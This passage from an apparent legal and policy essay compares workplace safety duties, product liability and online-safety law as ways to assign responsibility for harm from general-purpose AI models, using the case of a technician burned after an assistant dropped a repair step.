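A decade later the government did a similar study, Safe Work Australia's *Work-related fatalities associated with unsafe design of machinery, plant and powered tools* (2014), which covers deaths from 2006 to 2011. The table compares the results of the two studies. Only the earlier one had a separate "probable" category.

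| Study | Deaths examined | Design definitely or probably contributed | Possibly contributed | Not involved | Could not tell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driscoll and colleagues, 2000–02 | 210 | 77 | 29 | 61 | 43 |
| Safe Work Australia, 2006–11 | 639 | 63 | 125 | 335 | 116 |

The later study's headline figure of 36% combines definite and possible cases and leaves out the deaths that nobody could classify. Counted the same way, the earlier study's figure would be 63%, not 37%. Safe Work Australia thought this suggested some improvement, but warned that the two studies had different scopes and that both relied on subjective judgments.

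Only 12% of the later deaths that the agency could classify were definite cases. Its "possible" group also includes deaths that modern safety devices would have prevented, even if those devices were not on sale when the manufacturer built the machine. A designer would not have breached a duty by leaving out a device that did not yet exist. However, the earlier team thought its figures were probably too low, because police and coroners had not been looking for design faults.

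These studies give good reason to think that design matters, but they did not test whether a legal duty on designers makes design safer. The closest evidence in the 2014 report is about tractors. A new plant standard in 1994 included rollover frames, and deaths from tractor rollovers fell from 40 in 1989–92 to 17 in 2004–07. There was no comparison group, and the states adopted the standard at different times. The standard was also a specific rule about a specific device, and the agency presents it as an example of a standard employers must meet. So a government could reasonably take the tractor figures as support for detailed technical rules instead of a general duty on designers.

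The 2014 report also acknowledges that better systems of work might have saved the worker in nearly all the cases, so design is not the only factor. In one case, both design and management failed. A man died after the rollers of a box-making machine caught his clothing. The business had not looked for hazards before putting the machine into service, and its training and supervision were inadequate. Guards and an interlock, which keeps the rollers still while the conveyor is raised, were added afterwards at a cost of about $6,000.

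### Whether the evidence carries over to software

One could object that evidence about tractors and presses has little bearing on software, and for the percentages this is right. Driscoll and colleagues say their data could not show the effects of the design of systems and processes, and their 37% is not an estimate for AI. Some of the reasoning does not carry over either, because a rollover frame protects a driver who does nothing, while even a perfectly written repair procedure protects only a technician who follows it.

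Supporters of a developer's duty need to show only that designers' choices can cause harm that users cannot easily prevent, so they do not need the percentages. For software, Hilbert cites an analysis of 151 independent audits, which found that about 8% to 10% of algorithmic recommendations were potentially harmful, with similar results across platforms. "Potentially harmful" is a much looser test than a death recorded by a coroner, but the consistency suggests that a few careless users do not explain the problem.

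American courts have also begun to treat features of software as design choices. In *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a judge allowed claims about beauty filters, weak age checks and features that maximise engagement because these were product decisions, separate from what users had posted. The jury awarded damages against Meta and Google and found that they had acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud". Another court treated a whole chatbot, made by Character Technologies, as a product. These were civil claims that didn't involve workplaces, and they show only that courts accept software design as a possible cause of harm, not how often it causes harm.

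The case for addressing hazards at the source is stronger in one respect for hosted software than for machinery, because a company can replace a hosted model for all its customers at once. Old machines stay in use for decades, and a company cannot recall every unguarded press in the country. When Australian inspectors audited about 1,070 powered machines, they found hazards that the workplace had not adequately controlled on 334 of them. The advantage of hosted software disappears if the developer has published the model's weights, since old copies will then stay in use much as old machines do.

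General-purpose use is a separate difficulty, though physical equipment offers a small precedent. Driscoll and colleagues observed that farmers commonly use quad bikes for work the bikes were not specifically designed for, and suggested that manufacturers could reasonably be expected to anticipate such uses.

### From the 1974 Act to online platforms

Legislators have already tried to apply a general safety duty to one part of the software industry, online platforms. Woods and Perrin first sketched the idea, according to the University of Essex's *Tackling online harms*, and published it in 2018 as a series of blog posts for the Carnegie UK Trust. Their updated version, *Internet Harm Reduction* (2019), acknowledged health and safety legislation as a source of the approach.

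In their full report that April, Woods and Perrin compared several regulatory systems, including those for broadcasting, data protection and waste, and took the duties in the 1974 Act as their starting point. They liked its goal-setting approach because Parliament does not have to rewrite the rules whenever the technology changes. They also noted that respondents to a review of British safety law had overwhelmingly supported the "reasonably practicable" standard.

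They borrowed from the duties of employers and of people who control premises. In their view, a social media company has built a public space and should keep it reasonably safe, as the owner of a building must. Their description of the 1974 Act covers employers' duties to staff and the public but does not mention section 6, on designers and suppliers. The precedent is therefore looser than it first appears, because a platform runs the place where the harm happens, while a model developer's product is usually used in a place someone else runs.

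Woods and Perrin's proposal would have given individuals no right to sue for a breach, keeping a feature of safety law that its critics dislike. They were wary of criminal penalties like those in the 1974 Act, which they thought risky where free speech was involved, and preferred large fines based on turnover.

Government and Parliament did not adopt the general duty. By December 2019, Woods was already worried, in *The Statutory Duty of Care and Fundamental Freedoms*, that the government's plans focused too much on removing content after complaints. When the bill appeared, Carnegie UK Trust noted in *Is the regime systemic?* that "there is no overarching duty of care". The Online Safety Act 2023 instead contains a series of duties, many of them tied to kinds of content such as illegal material and material harmful to children.

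In *The dangers of pluralisation* (The Policymaker, 2024), Woods and Rys Farthing, of the campaign group Reset Australia, describe two problems with this. Some harmful designs, such as screens that trick people into unintended choices, don't fit any category of content. The content duties also push companies to assess their systems after harmful posts appear, whereas a general duty is meant to make the systems safe beforehand. Woods is defending her own proposal, but the point about gaps between content categories seems sound.

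Late in the bill's passage, the House of Lords secured an objective that services should be "safe by design". According to *Safety by design*, Ofcom, the communications regulator that Woods and Perrin had wanted for the job, said little in its consultation documents about how companies should achieve this. Only Ofcom's role, the risk assessments and the fines linked to revenue remain from the original plan.

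Something similar could happen to a bill on AI models. Politicians find it easier to argue about bad outputs than about testing, and a list of forbidden outputs would probably not include a repair procedure with one step missing.

### The online duties in practice

By October 2026 Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, worth more than £7 million in total. Only two providers had paid, and their payments totalled £135,000, less than 2% of the amount owed. These figures come from *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter from Ofcom's head of online safety to a House of Lords committee. Griffiths explained that most of the early cases involved small services based overseas, some of which had arranged their affairs to avoid enforcement. He added that Ofcom cannot ask a court to block a service or cut off its income merely because it has not paid a fine.

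Even so, the fines have sometimes changed behaviour. In September Ofcom (2026) fined a pornography provider £700,000 for having no age checks and another £30,000 for ignoring a request for information, and the site brought in age checks. But it is much simpler to establish whether a site checks ages than whether a company has designed its whole system with reasonable care.

Ofcom's dealings with X, the social network, are probably a better guide to how a regulator would handle a large AI developer. In October Ofcom (2026) announced that X had submitted its first quarterly report on how it handles user reports of suspected hate and terror content. Ofcom also gave an update on its investigation into Grok, the AI chatbot on X. Griffiths expects bigger companies to pay their fines, since they usually have assets in Britain that a court can seize.

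### Australia's digital duty of care

Australia considered the same idea in its 2024 review of online safety legislation. The review's terms of reference included a duty of care and listed two possible models, the British Act and the primary duty in work health and safety law, but not the designer's duty. The government published its response in April 2026 and set out how the duty would work in a May design paper, *A Digital Duty of Care for Australia* (2026).

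Parliament passed the bill on 25 November. Under the new duty, platforms must give Australians a safe online environment in which they are "protected from seriously harmful material and conduct" (The Point, *What is the Digital Duty of Care, and will it work?*, 2026). In September, a University of Technology Sydney analysis of the draft had found this wording narrow (UTS, 2026). The obligation could in theory extend to any kind of risk, but the definition of a safe environment limits it to content and conduct. Australia's law is therefore closer to a single duty than Britain's, but it is limited in much the same way.

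Australia's digital duty of care also went beyond both Woods and Perrin's plan and workplace safety law by letting people sue. *Parliament passes Digital Duty of Care legislation* (So, 2026) quotes Tina Popa, a law lecturer at RMIT University, who welcomed the change because the original framework had offered nothing to people already harmed. Penalties can reach 5% of global revenue. The Greens' deal with the government got the bill through, and their spokesperson Sarah Hanson-Young defended it with the argument that supporters of a developer's duty would use, that "every product sold in Australia must meet basic safety standards".

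The law covers providers of AI chatbots as well as social media, games and apps, according to Telecompaper's *Australia passes Digital Duty of Care legislation for online platforms*. Some companies that train general-purpose models will therefore owe a preventive duty to the people who use their chatbots. That duty is unlikely to help the injured technician, because a repair procedure with a missing step does not look much like seriously harmful material, and a developer that only sells other businesses access to its model may not count as a chatbot provider.

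## The case for leaving the duty with deployers

The repair company could have prevented the technician's burn without knowing anything about AI, by requiring staff to isolate the power before opening any machine, whatever the tablet showed, and checking that they did. This rule costs very little, and it would have worked whether the model, the software firm's instructions or the manual had left out the step. Safe Work Australia made a similar point about nearly all the deaths in its 2014 study.

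Those who would leave the duty with deployers think most AI risks at work are like this one. The deployer chooses the tasks, the workers and the supervision, so on this view a separate duty on the developer would add cost but little protection.

### Judging risk in context

How dangerous an AI mistake is depends mostly on where it happens. The model that left out the isolation step could just as easily leave a step out of a travel itinerary, and nobody would get hurt. Even in one workshop, the risk differs between a worker who has cut the power out of habit for twenty years and one in her first month. Under safety law, the duty depends on how likely an injury is and how bad it would be. The repair company can estimate both, but the developer can't because it doesn't know about the job.

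Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that one set of rules can cover a tool that does one kind of thing, such as screening job applicants, because it raises similar concerns wherever people use it. A general-purpose model has no single purpose, so rules that apply to every use have to ignore the details that make a particular use dangerous. Regulators are then left with technical features, such as a model's size or the computing power used to train it, which are often poor guides to harm, and the resulting rules are "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

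Wang and colleagues' argument about testing bears more directly on a designer's duty. Developers of a single-task tool can check it against examples with known answers, and other people can repeat the check. Testers of a general-purpose model mostly measure broad abilities such as reasoning, often with multiple-choice questions, and Wang and colleagues say these scores are often only weakly related to performance on real jobs. Further training and a customer's instructions can also change how the model behaves, so the developer's results may not hold for the finished product.

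This is a good reason to doubt that a developer's tests could ever be enough. It is a weaker reason to impose no duty on developers, because much of the paper's criticism concerns fixed technical thresholds, which a duty to do what is reasonably practicable does not have. Wang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that rules tend to catch too much or too little mainly because they are rules rather than open-ended standards. They also write that "None of this means that upstream providers should be exempt from responsibility", since there are few such companies and they keep control of the core of the system.

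The generality of AI models can even be an argument for a flexible duty. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* defends negligence as the main basis for American lawsuits against developers, partly because a flexible rule suits a technology with so many uses. He also thinks lawsuits alone are inadequate and wants regulation that applies before harm occurs.

### Steel, electricity and motors

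Another version of the argument compares a model to an input, such as steel or electricity. People don't blame the steelmaker for a badly welded bridge, or the power company for a faulty toaster. In a statement published on a US Senate website, Ng, a computer scientist who founded the Google Brain research team, argued that the electric motor is a technology and that regulators should focus on the products that contain it. He has warned elsewhere that if the law held motor makers liable for every harmful use, they would shut down or make motors too small to be useful.

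The warning poses a dilemma for a safety duty. If a developer can comply by telling everyone to check the model's answers, the duty adds nothing, since developers routinely say that already. If the duty demands more, the easiest way to comply may be to refuse risky work, either by forbidding maintenance uses in the terms or by training the model to decline questions about live machinery. A large manufacturer might negotiate an exception, but a software firm with five staff probably could not. The technician would then have no assistant and might have nothing better to use instead.

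Suppliers have reacted this way before. In the 1980s a small Texas company, Vitek, used DuPont's Teflon in jaw implants that broke down inside patients. DuPont won the main cases, but defending them cost far more than the sales were worth, and it stopped selling materials for permanent implants. In 1998 Congress, worried about shortages, passed a law that shielded suppliers of implant materials. However, DuPont faced many private lawsuits, and nobody in Britain or Australia can sue for a breach of the upstream duties. A developer there would weigh the risk of prosecution, which is probably a smaller pressure.

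The comparison with steel also works less well outside the United States, because the upstream duties in Australia and Britain also cover substances. A company that sells a solvent with many uses must, within reason, test it and tell customers about its hazards, but it does not have to inspect each customer's factory. This duty is still meaningful, though it mainly concerns properties the solvent has wherever it is used, such as flammability.

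A model also has some properties of this kind, possibly including a tendency to shorten long procedures. But a model's behavior changes with the customer's instructions, unlike a solvent's flammability, so its developer can say less in advance about how the product will behave. A developer that hosts its model, however, handles every request, whereas a steelmaker has no control over the steel after delivery.

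### Who holds this view

It is hard to find anyone in Australia who has argued outright for leaving the duty with deployers. Business groups have opposed new AI duties on employers, but we can't infer from this what they think about duties on developers. The Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD), which has more than 53,000 members, told Safe Work Australia in November 2025 that separate AI safety laws were justified only where existing law left a serious gap, and cited advice from the law firm King & Wood Mallesons that there were no major gaps. It was concerned about duplication, the cumulative burden of regulation, and different rules in different states. It wanted the law to treat AI "just as with any new plant, process, or system of work". Designers of new plant have duties, but the AICD did not discuss those duties.

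It also said in its submission that many organisations are still working out where they use AI, and that some may not know their employees use it at all. This makes it hard to rely on deployers alone, because a business that does not know where it uses AI cannot assess the risk in context, however well it knows the job.

Business NSW, an employers' group, raised narrower concerns. Greenwood (2026), in *New Digital Work Systems Laws*, worried that union officials inspecting a builder's software under the New South Wales Act might see its profit margins or the date of an expensive concrete pour. She also wanted clearer definitions, but did not mention the companies that make the software.

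American advocates are more explicit. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies and has campaigned for years against rules on AI development. Writing for the firm, Perault (2025) argued in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* that governments have long regulated how people use technology but not how companies make it. "No single law regulates how computers are built", he wrote. This is a poor guide to British or Australian law. Safe Work Australia lists computers as plant, so a company that designs them for offices in Sydney already has a designer's duty.

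The firm's objection about cost is stronger. In its guide to liability rules, a16z argued that audits, impact assessments and compulsory disclosures take money and staff that large companies have and start-ups lack. A duty on developers could therefore protect the biggest developers from competition, which is a real risk for a small company training its own model. But most small firms in the chain are integrators and deployers, and they would carry the cost if developers did not. A repair company with twelve staff is less able to pay for testing than almost any developer.

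The firm does not oppose every obligation on developers either. The federal plan a16z published begins with "Punish harmful uses of AI", but it also calls for a national standard on model transparency. The summary of a16z's podcast *How Should AI Be Regulated?*, with Perault and two colleagues, presents the focus on use as the right policy until people better understand AI's additional risks.

Opponents of California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed, made similar arguments in 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to assess whether they could cause or enable catastrophic harm. Fortune (2024) reported critics' complaint that the bill's focus on models left developers afraid of liability for whatever their customers did with those models. Lindsey (2026) sorts the criticisms into doubts that the bill would prevent harm and fears that it would slow development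 and stifle competition.

The White House has since taken up part of the argument. Its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked Congress to override some state AI laws. According to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*, the proposal would bar states from regulating AI development or penalising developers for other people's unlawful conduct involving their models. Opinion in Congress is divided. In September a bipartisan group of senators pushed for civil and criminal liability for the makers as well as the users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

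Britain's 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, favoured leaving AI to existing regulators, who would judge it by what it does in a particular setting. At that stage, the government chose not to change how the law divides responsibility along the supply chain. But in its February 2024 response to the consultation, it accepted that existing law often places responsibility on deployers who may be badly placed to deal with a model's risks, and it discussed binding requirements for developers of the most capable general-purpose models.

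Much of the American debate is about misuse. Wang and colleagues note that the law does not hold telephone makers liable for crimes that people plan over the phone, and the White House proposal concerns other people's unlawful acts. But the technician asked the assistant the kind of question it was sold to answer, and the answer was wrong. A closer comparison would be a telephone that gives its owner an electric shock, and few people would want to excuse its maker.

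### American rules on parts and expert users

American tort law, which decides who must compensate an injured person, has three rules that support a narrow role for developers. Under the component parts doctrine, which is the closest to the argument about inputs, a company that supplies a sound part is usually not liable when another company builds it into a dangerous product. In a leading case over the Vitek implants, *In re TMJ Implants* (1996), a federal appeals court upheld judgment for DuPont, the Teflon supplier, because Teflon was safe for most purposes and the danger came from the use Vitek chose. Courts in these cases reason that a supplier of chains, valves or sand cannot become an expert on every product that might contain them.

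The reasoning fits quite well if the software firm takes Vitek's place and the developer takes DuPont's. But it makes the software firm responsible, since that firm built the finished product. It doesn't support holding the repair company solely responsible.

The sophisticated user rule limits a manufacturer's duty to warn. In *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008), an air-conditioning technician said that a manufacturer should have warned him that heating refrigerant lines can produce a poisonous gas. The California Supreme Court held that manufacturers need not warn trained professionals about dangers their trade knows or should know, even if a particular worker did not know them. A developer could use the same defence against the technician with the burned hand, because anyone who repairs machines should know to isolate the power.

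That defence covers the danger of live parts, which the trade knows about, but it doesn't obviously cover an AI assistant's tendency to leave steps out, which the trade may not know about. In *When the Tool Breaks*, Austin Litle, Morris and Das (2026) similarly argue that a vendor of AI tools for lawyers has not adequately warned its professional customers if it knows how often its product invents things and still markets it as reliable. They also point to cases in which American courts treated Jeppesen's charts for pilots as products, even though the people who relied on them were professionals.

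Under the learned intermediary rule, a drug company can normally warn the doctor who prescribes a drug instead of the patient who takes it. The phrase comes from *Sterling Drug v. Cornish* (1966), in which chloroquine had damaged a patient's eyesight. The company lost because it had not adequately warned doctors of this risk to some patients. A developer that relied on this rule would have to show that it had told the software firm or the repair company what it knew. That is close to what the Australian and British information duties already require of suppliers.

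### AI cases in 2025 and 2026

The best-known ruling on component parts and AI is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), from the federal district court for the Middle District of Florida. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to chatbots on the Character.AI app, took his own life. She argued that Google, which did not sell the app, was liable as the maker of a component.

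The judge said that a component maker is liable if the part itself was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker substantially participated in integrating the part into the product, and the integration made the product defective and caused the harm. She said that Google had not supplied a component if the app's creators had merely used technology similar to a model that Google had built earlier and described publicly. But she let the claim go ahead because Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology, and had provided computing services without which the app could not have existed.

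The judge contrasted this with an earlier case in which a car seat maker had worked with the car company on the design. The court in that case held that this alone was not substantial participation.

*Garcia* decided little, because the judge had to assume at that stage that the allegations were true. Google denied them. Its spokesman said that the two companies were entirely separate and that Google had no part in making or running the app, according to TechSpot's *Court lets mother sue Google, Character.ai over Daenerys Targaryen chatbot's role*. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported that the parties agreed to settle in January 2026 and that the court dismissed the case. No jury therefore considered the component claim. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* treats the ruling as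 a warning to the whole supply chain, including model developers and cloud providers. That warning is reasonable for a company planning its defence, but it makes the ruling sound firmer than it was.

Developers have won cases, but mostly by showing that they took care. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court rejected a defamation claim over false statements by ChatGPT. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reports that the court relied on OpenAI's warnings to users and its extensive efforts to reduce such errors. The Hangzhou Internet Court reached a similar result that December, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026). The provider had used the safeguards common in the industry and had told users that answers might be wrong. Both courts examined the developer's conduct, as a safety regulator would, and neither excused the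 developer on the ground that only the user was responsible.

No court seems to have decided an AI case under the sophisticated user or learned intermediary rule. In one case that came close, a lawyer facing discipline over AI-generated errors in a brief sued OpenAI, but the federal judge declined to hear her state-law product liability claims (Mealey's, *OpenAI, Court Officials Escape Claims Over Attorney's AI-Disciplinary Referral*, 2026). Medicine would be the natural place for the learned intermediary rule, but HLC's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* found little case law there and no clear framework for claims against AI developers.

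The largest group of pending cases is against OpenAI, which both trains the model and sells ChatGPT, so the model is not a component and there is no separate integrator to blame. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT caused psychological harm, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

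Litigants also dispute what developers could have foreseen. OpenAI has asked a Florida court to dismiss a claim over a mass shooting, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned, as Law360 reported in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In another case, the Daily Journal reported, a federal judge refused to pause a wrongful death claim, partly because failure to warn depends on the specific risks the defendant knew about.

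### Which developers the component rule would protect

A developer that sells its own chatbot or workplace assistant cannot rely on the component parts doctrine, because it makes the finished product. If the repair company had simply given its staff ChatGPT, OpenAI would have been in the position of the press maker.

A developer that helps build a customer's product also risks liability. If its engineers had trained the model further on repair manuals and written the instructions for the maintenance assistant, a court could well call that substantial participation. The car seat case suggests that some collaboration does not create liability, but a seat does the same job in every car, while the engineers would be changing how the model behaves for this particular use.

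Ordinary hosted access, which the software firm in the example has, is the doubtful case. The developer sells the same service to thousands of customers and may know nothing about this one, which resembles DuPont. However, Garcia's claim succeeded at the first stage partly because the app could not have worked without Google's computers, and the same is true of any product that depends on a hosted model. A court that applied that reasoning literally would treat nearly every hosting developer as a participant. More likely, a court would stress that Google had allegedly contributed technology as well, and had a much closer relationship with its customer than most developers have.

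A developer that publishes its model's weights and has no further contact with the people who use them is the least likely to count as a participant. But the *Garcia* ruling on publicly available technology does not fully protect such a developer, because that ruling concerned a company that had allegedly built something similar, while a firm that downloads the weights puts the developer's actual component into its product.

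Any of these developers could still be liable if the part itself is defective, but it isn't clear what that means for a model. A batch of Teflon can be checked against a specification, but there is no agreed standard for how often a general-purpose model may drop a step, and every model makes mistakes. Further training makes the question harder. Wang and colleagues point out that the component doctrine assumes the part and the product remain separable, whereas an adapted model can't be taken apart to see which company caused which behaviour. They expect this to make lawsuits longer and more expensive. This difficulty would matter less to a safety regulator, who does not have to prove what caused an injury.

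*AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025) draws a wider set of tests from the law on component suppliers:

- the relative expertise of the companies involved;
- the stage at which safety measures would be most efficient;
- the setting in which the deployer uses the system;
- whether the supplier should have foreseen the particular use and risk;
- how far each company contributed to the harm.

In the maintenance example, the setting is clearly a reason to place the duty on the repair company, while expertise about the model is a reason to place it on the developer. Foresight depends on what the developer knew about technical uses. If its records showed that the model dropped steps from long procedures, and it still advertised the model for summarising technical documents, it would be hard to call the model a sound part. The repair company could have protected the technician with a rule about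 isolating the power, but it could not have corrected the advertisement.

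## The case for strict liability or direct rules on frontier developers

Under a designer's duty, a developer that had taken every reasonably practicable step would have committed no offence, even though the technician's hand was burned. Some critics therefore think reasonableness is the wrong test, and want developers to pay for harm whether or not anyone was careless. Others worry more about disasters than about injuries like this one, and want specific rules for the companies that train the most capable models, usually called frontier models.

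### How careful to be and how much to do

Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, contributed most to the economic case for strict liability. In *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), he distinguished a company's decision about how carefully to do something from its decision about how much of it to do.

Suppose a developer earns $2.5 million a year by selling access to its model for maintenance work. Without special testing, the model's mistakes cause $5 million a year in injuries. A $1 million testing programme would reduce that to $2 million, and any further testing would cost more than it saved. Under negligence, a court would expect the developer to run the programme, and the developer would do so because it would then owe nothing for the remaining injuries. Under strict liability, it would also run the programme, because testing and the remaining injuries would together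 cost it $3 million instead of $5 million. Both rules therefore lead the developer to take the right amount of care.

Under negligence, workers and their insurers bear the cost of the remaining $2 million of injuries, and the developer makes $1.5 million. Under strict liability, the developer would bear that cost and lose $500,000, so it would have to raise its price or stop selling the model for maintenance. Shavell concluded that negligence gives companies no reason to do less of an activity that stays dangerous even when done carefully. A designer's duty has much the same weakness, since a developer that has complied with it owes nothing for the injuries that still happen.

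But cutting back does not always make work safer, because the assistant may also prevent injuries, for example by reminding inexperienced technicians of steps they would have forgotten. Under strict liability the developer pays for the injuries its model causes, but it earns money for those it prevents only if customers will pay for a safer workshop. If they won't pay enough, the rule could drive a product off the market even though it makes work safer overall.

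Strict liability is also easier for courts to apply. Under negligence, a judge has to decide what tests a careful developer would have run, and may never learn about some of the choices that matter, such as what went into the training data. Under strict liability, the court has to determine only how much the harm cost and who caused it. The developer, which knows most about its own model, decides which precautions are worth taking. However, causation is the hard part of the technician's case.

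Strict liability works badly for companies that cannot pay for the harm they cause, a problem Shavell examined in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). If a company worth $100 million has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in harm, the expected harm is $100 million. But the company can lose only what it owns, so its own expected loss is $1 million, and it has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. Negligence works a little better because a company that meets the standard of care owes nothing, while one that just misses it may lose everything. But if proper care costs more than $1 million, the company will skip it under either rule.

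### Weil's proposal

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues that American courts should treat training and releasing advanced AI systems as an abnormally dangerous activity. Developers would then be strictly liable, as blasting companies already are. One of his reasons is that nobody yet knows how to make these systems reliably safe. Someone suing for negligence may therefore be unable to name a precaution that the developer should have taken, even if releasing the system created the danger.

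Weil's second proposal addresses harms too large to compensate through lawsuits. A bankrupt company can't pay damages, and a catastrophe might leave no courts to award them. So he would charge developers for that risk earlier, through punitive damages in smaller cases where an AI system failed in a way that could have been catastrophic. Suppose a release carries a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $100 million. If courts could expect ten smaller failures of the same type, each judgment would include $10 million in punitive damages. Such damages normally require malice or recklessness, and Weil would drop that requirement. He would also have legislators require developers of dangerous systems to carry liability insurance.

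The calculation depends on a probability that nobody can measure, and the two sides' experts would probably disagree about it by a factor of a thousand. American courts would also have to reconcile such awards with *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), in which the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. An extra $10 million on a $200,000 injury would be fifty times the compensation.

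Defenders of negligence can reply that it is stronger than Weil's argument implies. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) describes a 1932 American case in which the owners of a tugboat lost because it had no working radio receiver, although few tugs carried one. The court compared the cost of a receiver with the value of the lost cargo. A court could similarly find every AI developer negligent if a cheap test existed and none had run it. This doesn't fully answer Weil, who is most concerned about cases in which no such test exists.

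Insurance is a harder problem, because insurers set prices from past losses and have few to go on for frontier models. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, warn that strict liability for businesses that deploy AI agents would discourage them from using agents at all if they had no practical way to manage or insure the risk. They are promoting a registration system for AI agents that they think would help, but their warning applies equally to developers. One precedent is the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps liability for a nuclear accident at an amount tied to the insurance available to the industry. Kierans and colleagues point out that this gets victims paid quickly but does nothing to limit the harm an accident could cause.

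Support for strict liability grew after AI agents broke into other companies' systems in 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, lists three objections to it: it may not work, it could curtail open-source development, and it might push AI companies into their customers' markets. The second arises because a developer cannot control its model after publishing the weights, so it would be paying for strangers' mistakes. The third arises because a developer that must pay for every bad maintenance assistant built on its model may prefer to build the only one itself, and the software firm in the example would lose its business.

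Weil's proposals would probably do little for the technician, even if courts adopted all of them. American courts limit strict liability for dangerous activities to the kind of harm that makes the activity dangerous, so a blasting company isn't strictly liable if its delivery van hits a cyclist. An injury caused by a missing line in a repair procedure does not look like the kind of harm that makes frontier AI exceptionally dangerous. Workers' compensation also already pays her without proof of fault. For ordinary injuries at work, strict liability on developers would mainly change who ultimately bears the cost, though that might still improve developers' behaviour.

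Other American proposals are closer to ordinary product law. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, has drafted a model state bill that would classify frontier models as products and their developers as manufacturers, unless a third party has substantially altered the model. A federal bill, the AI LEAD Act, would let individuals as well as government lawyers sue developers and deployers (Faegre Drinker, *California's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act & More Developments*, 2025). Its definition of a developer includes anyone who "substantially modifies" a covered product (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*), so it would cover some integrators. Another federal bill, the RISE Act, would instead shield developers from lawsuits if they disclosed information about their training data and specifications (VentureBeat, *Senator's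 RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*, 2025).

### The new European product liability rules

Europe has gone furthest in applying product law to software. The revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 replaces a 1985 directive and covers products that reach the EU market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

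The directive's definition of a product expressly includes software. According to its preamble, this covers AI systems and software accessed over the internet, which avoids the difficulty of fitting hosted models into the Australian definition of plant. The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

If the technician's workshop were in Turin, she could sue the software firm as the manufacturer of the assistant. She could also sue the developer as the maker of a component, if the model was defective and made the assistant defective. Where both are liable, she can recover the full amount from either, and neither can exclude its liability to her by contract. A firm that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control becomes a manufacturer itself. The repair company could not claim for its own losses, because only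 natural persons can claim. The directive also excludes damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes.

Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider reasonably foreseeable use, the instructions, and the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after its release. This resembles the test for negligence, although it concerns the product rather than the maker's conduct. The directive's "strict" liability is therefore milder than Weil's, under which a developer would pay for harm even from a system that was as safe as anyone could make it.

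The directive helps claimants most by making their cases easier to prove. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to comply. It must also presume a defect if the product failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its causal link to her injury, is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. These rules would spare the technician much of the work of tracing the missing step to its cause.

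Several defences remain. A manufacturer is not liable if scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, though countries can restrict this defence. A component maker is not liable if the defect came from the design of the finished product or from its manufacturer's instructions, which is roughly the American component rule. Manufacturers can normally also argue that the defect appeared after the sale, but not if it comes from software or missing safety updates that they still control, as developers do when they host their models.

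The developer's best argument may be that the assistant's answer was only information. The preamble says that information is not a product, and gives e-books as an example. In *Krone* (2021), decided under the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that wrong advice in a health column did not make a newspaper a defective product, even though a reader was injured after following it and leaving grated horseradish on her skin for hours. But nobody at the software firm wrote the procedure with the missing step. The software produced it while doing the job the firm sold it for, and the directive treats the software as the product. The faulty answer is therefore probably better read as a defect in the software, though no court has yet had the chance to adopt that reading.

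The start date will also cause disputes, because products already on the market before 9 December stay under the old rules and it may be unclear when an updated model becomes a new product. Member states must also write the directive into national law by that date. Someone injured in a country that misses the deadline cannot rely directly on the directive against a private company, though the courts there must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

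The directive's advantage over a designer's duty is that it compensates people. It does little about a danger that has not yet hurt anyone, because it provides no inspector and creates no offence, and a developer that never tests anything breaks no rule until someone is injured. Australia's Consumer Law already has a broadly similar rule, which makes manufacturers pay for injuries caused by goods with a safety defect. However, section 146 excludes loss that a person could recover under workers' compensation, so the rule does not cover most injuries at work.

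The EU had also planned an AI Liability Directive, proposed by the European Commission in 2022, to help people sue over carelessness with AI, including by deployers. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not expect agreement. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, told Jahangir (2026) about the gaps this left and argued for trying again. One gap is that the product rules do not cover claims against careless deployers.

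### From reasonable care to published frameworks

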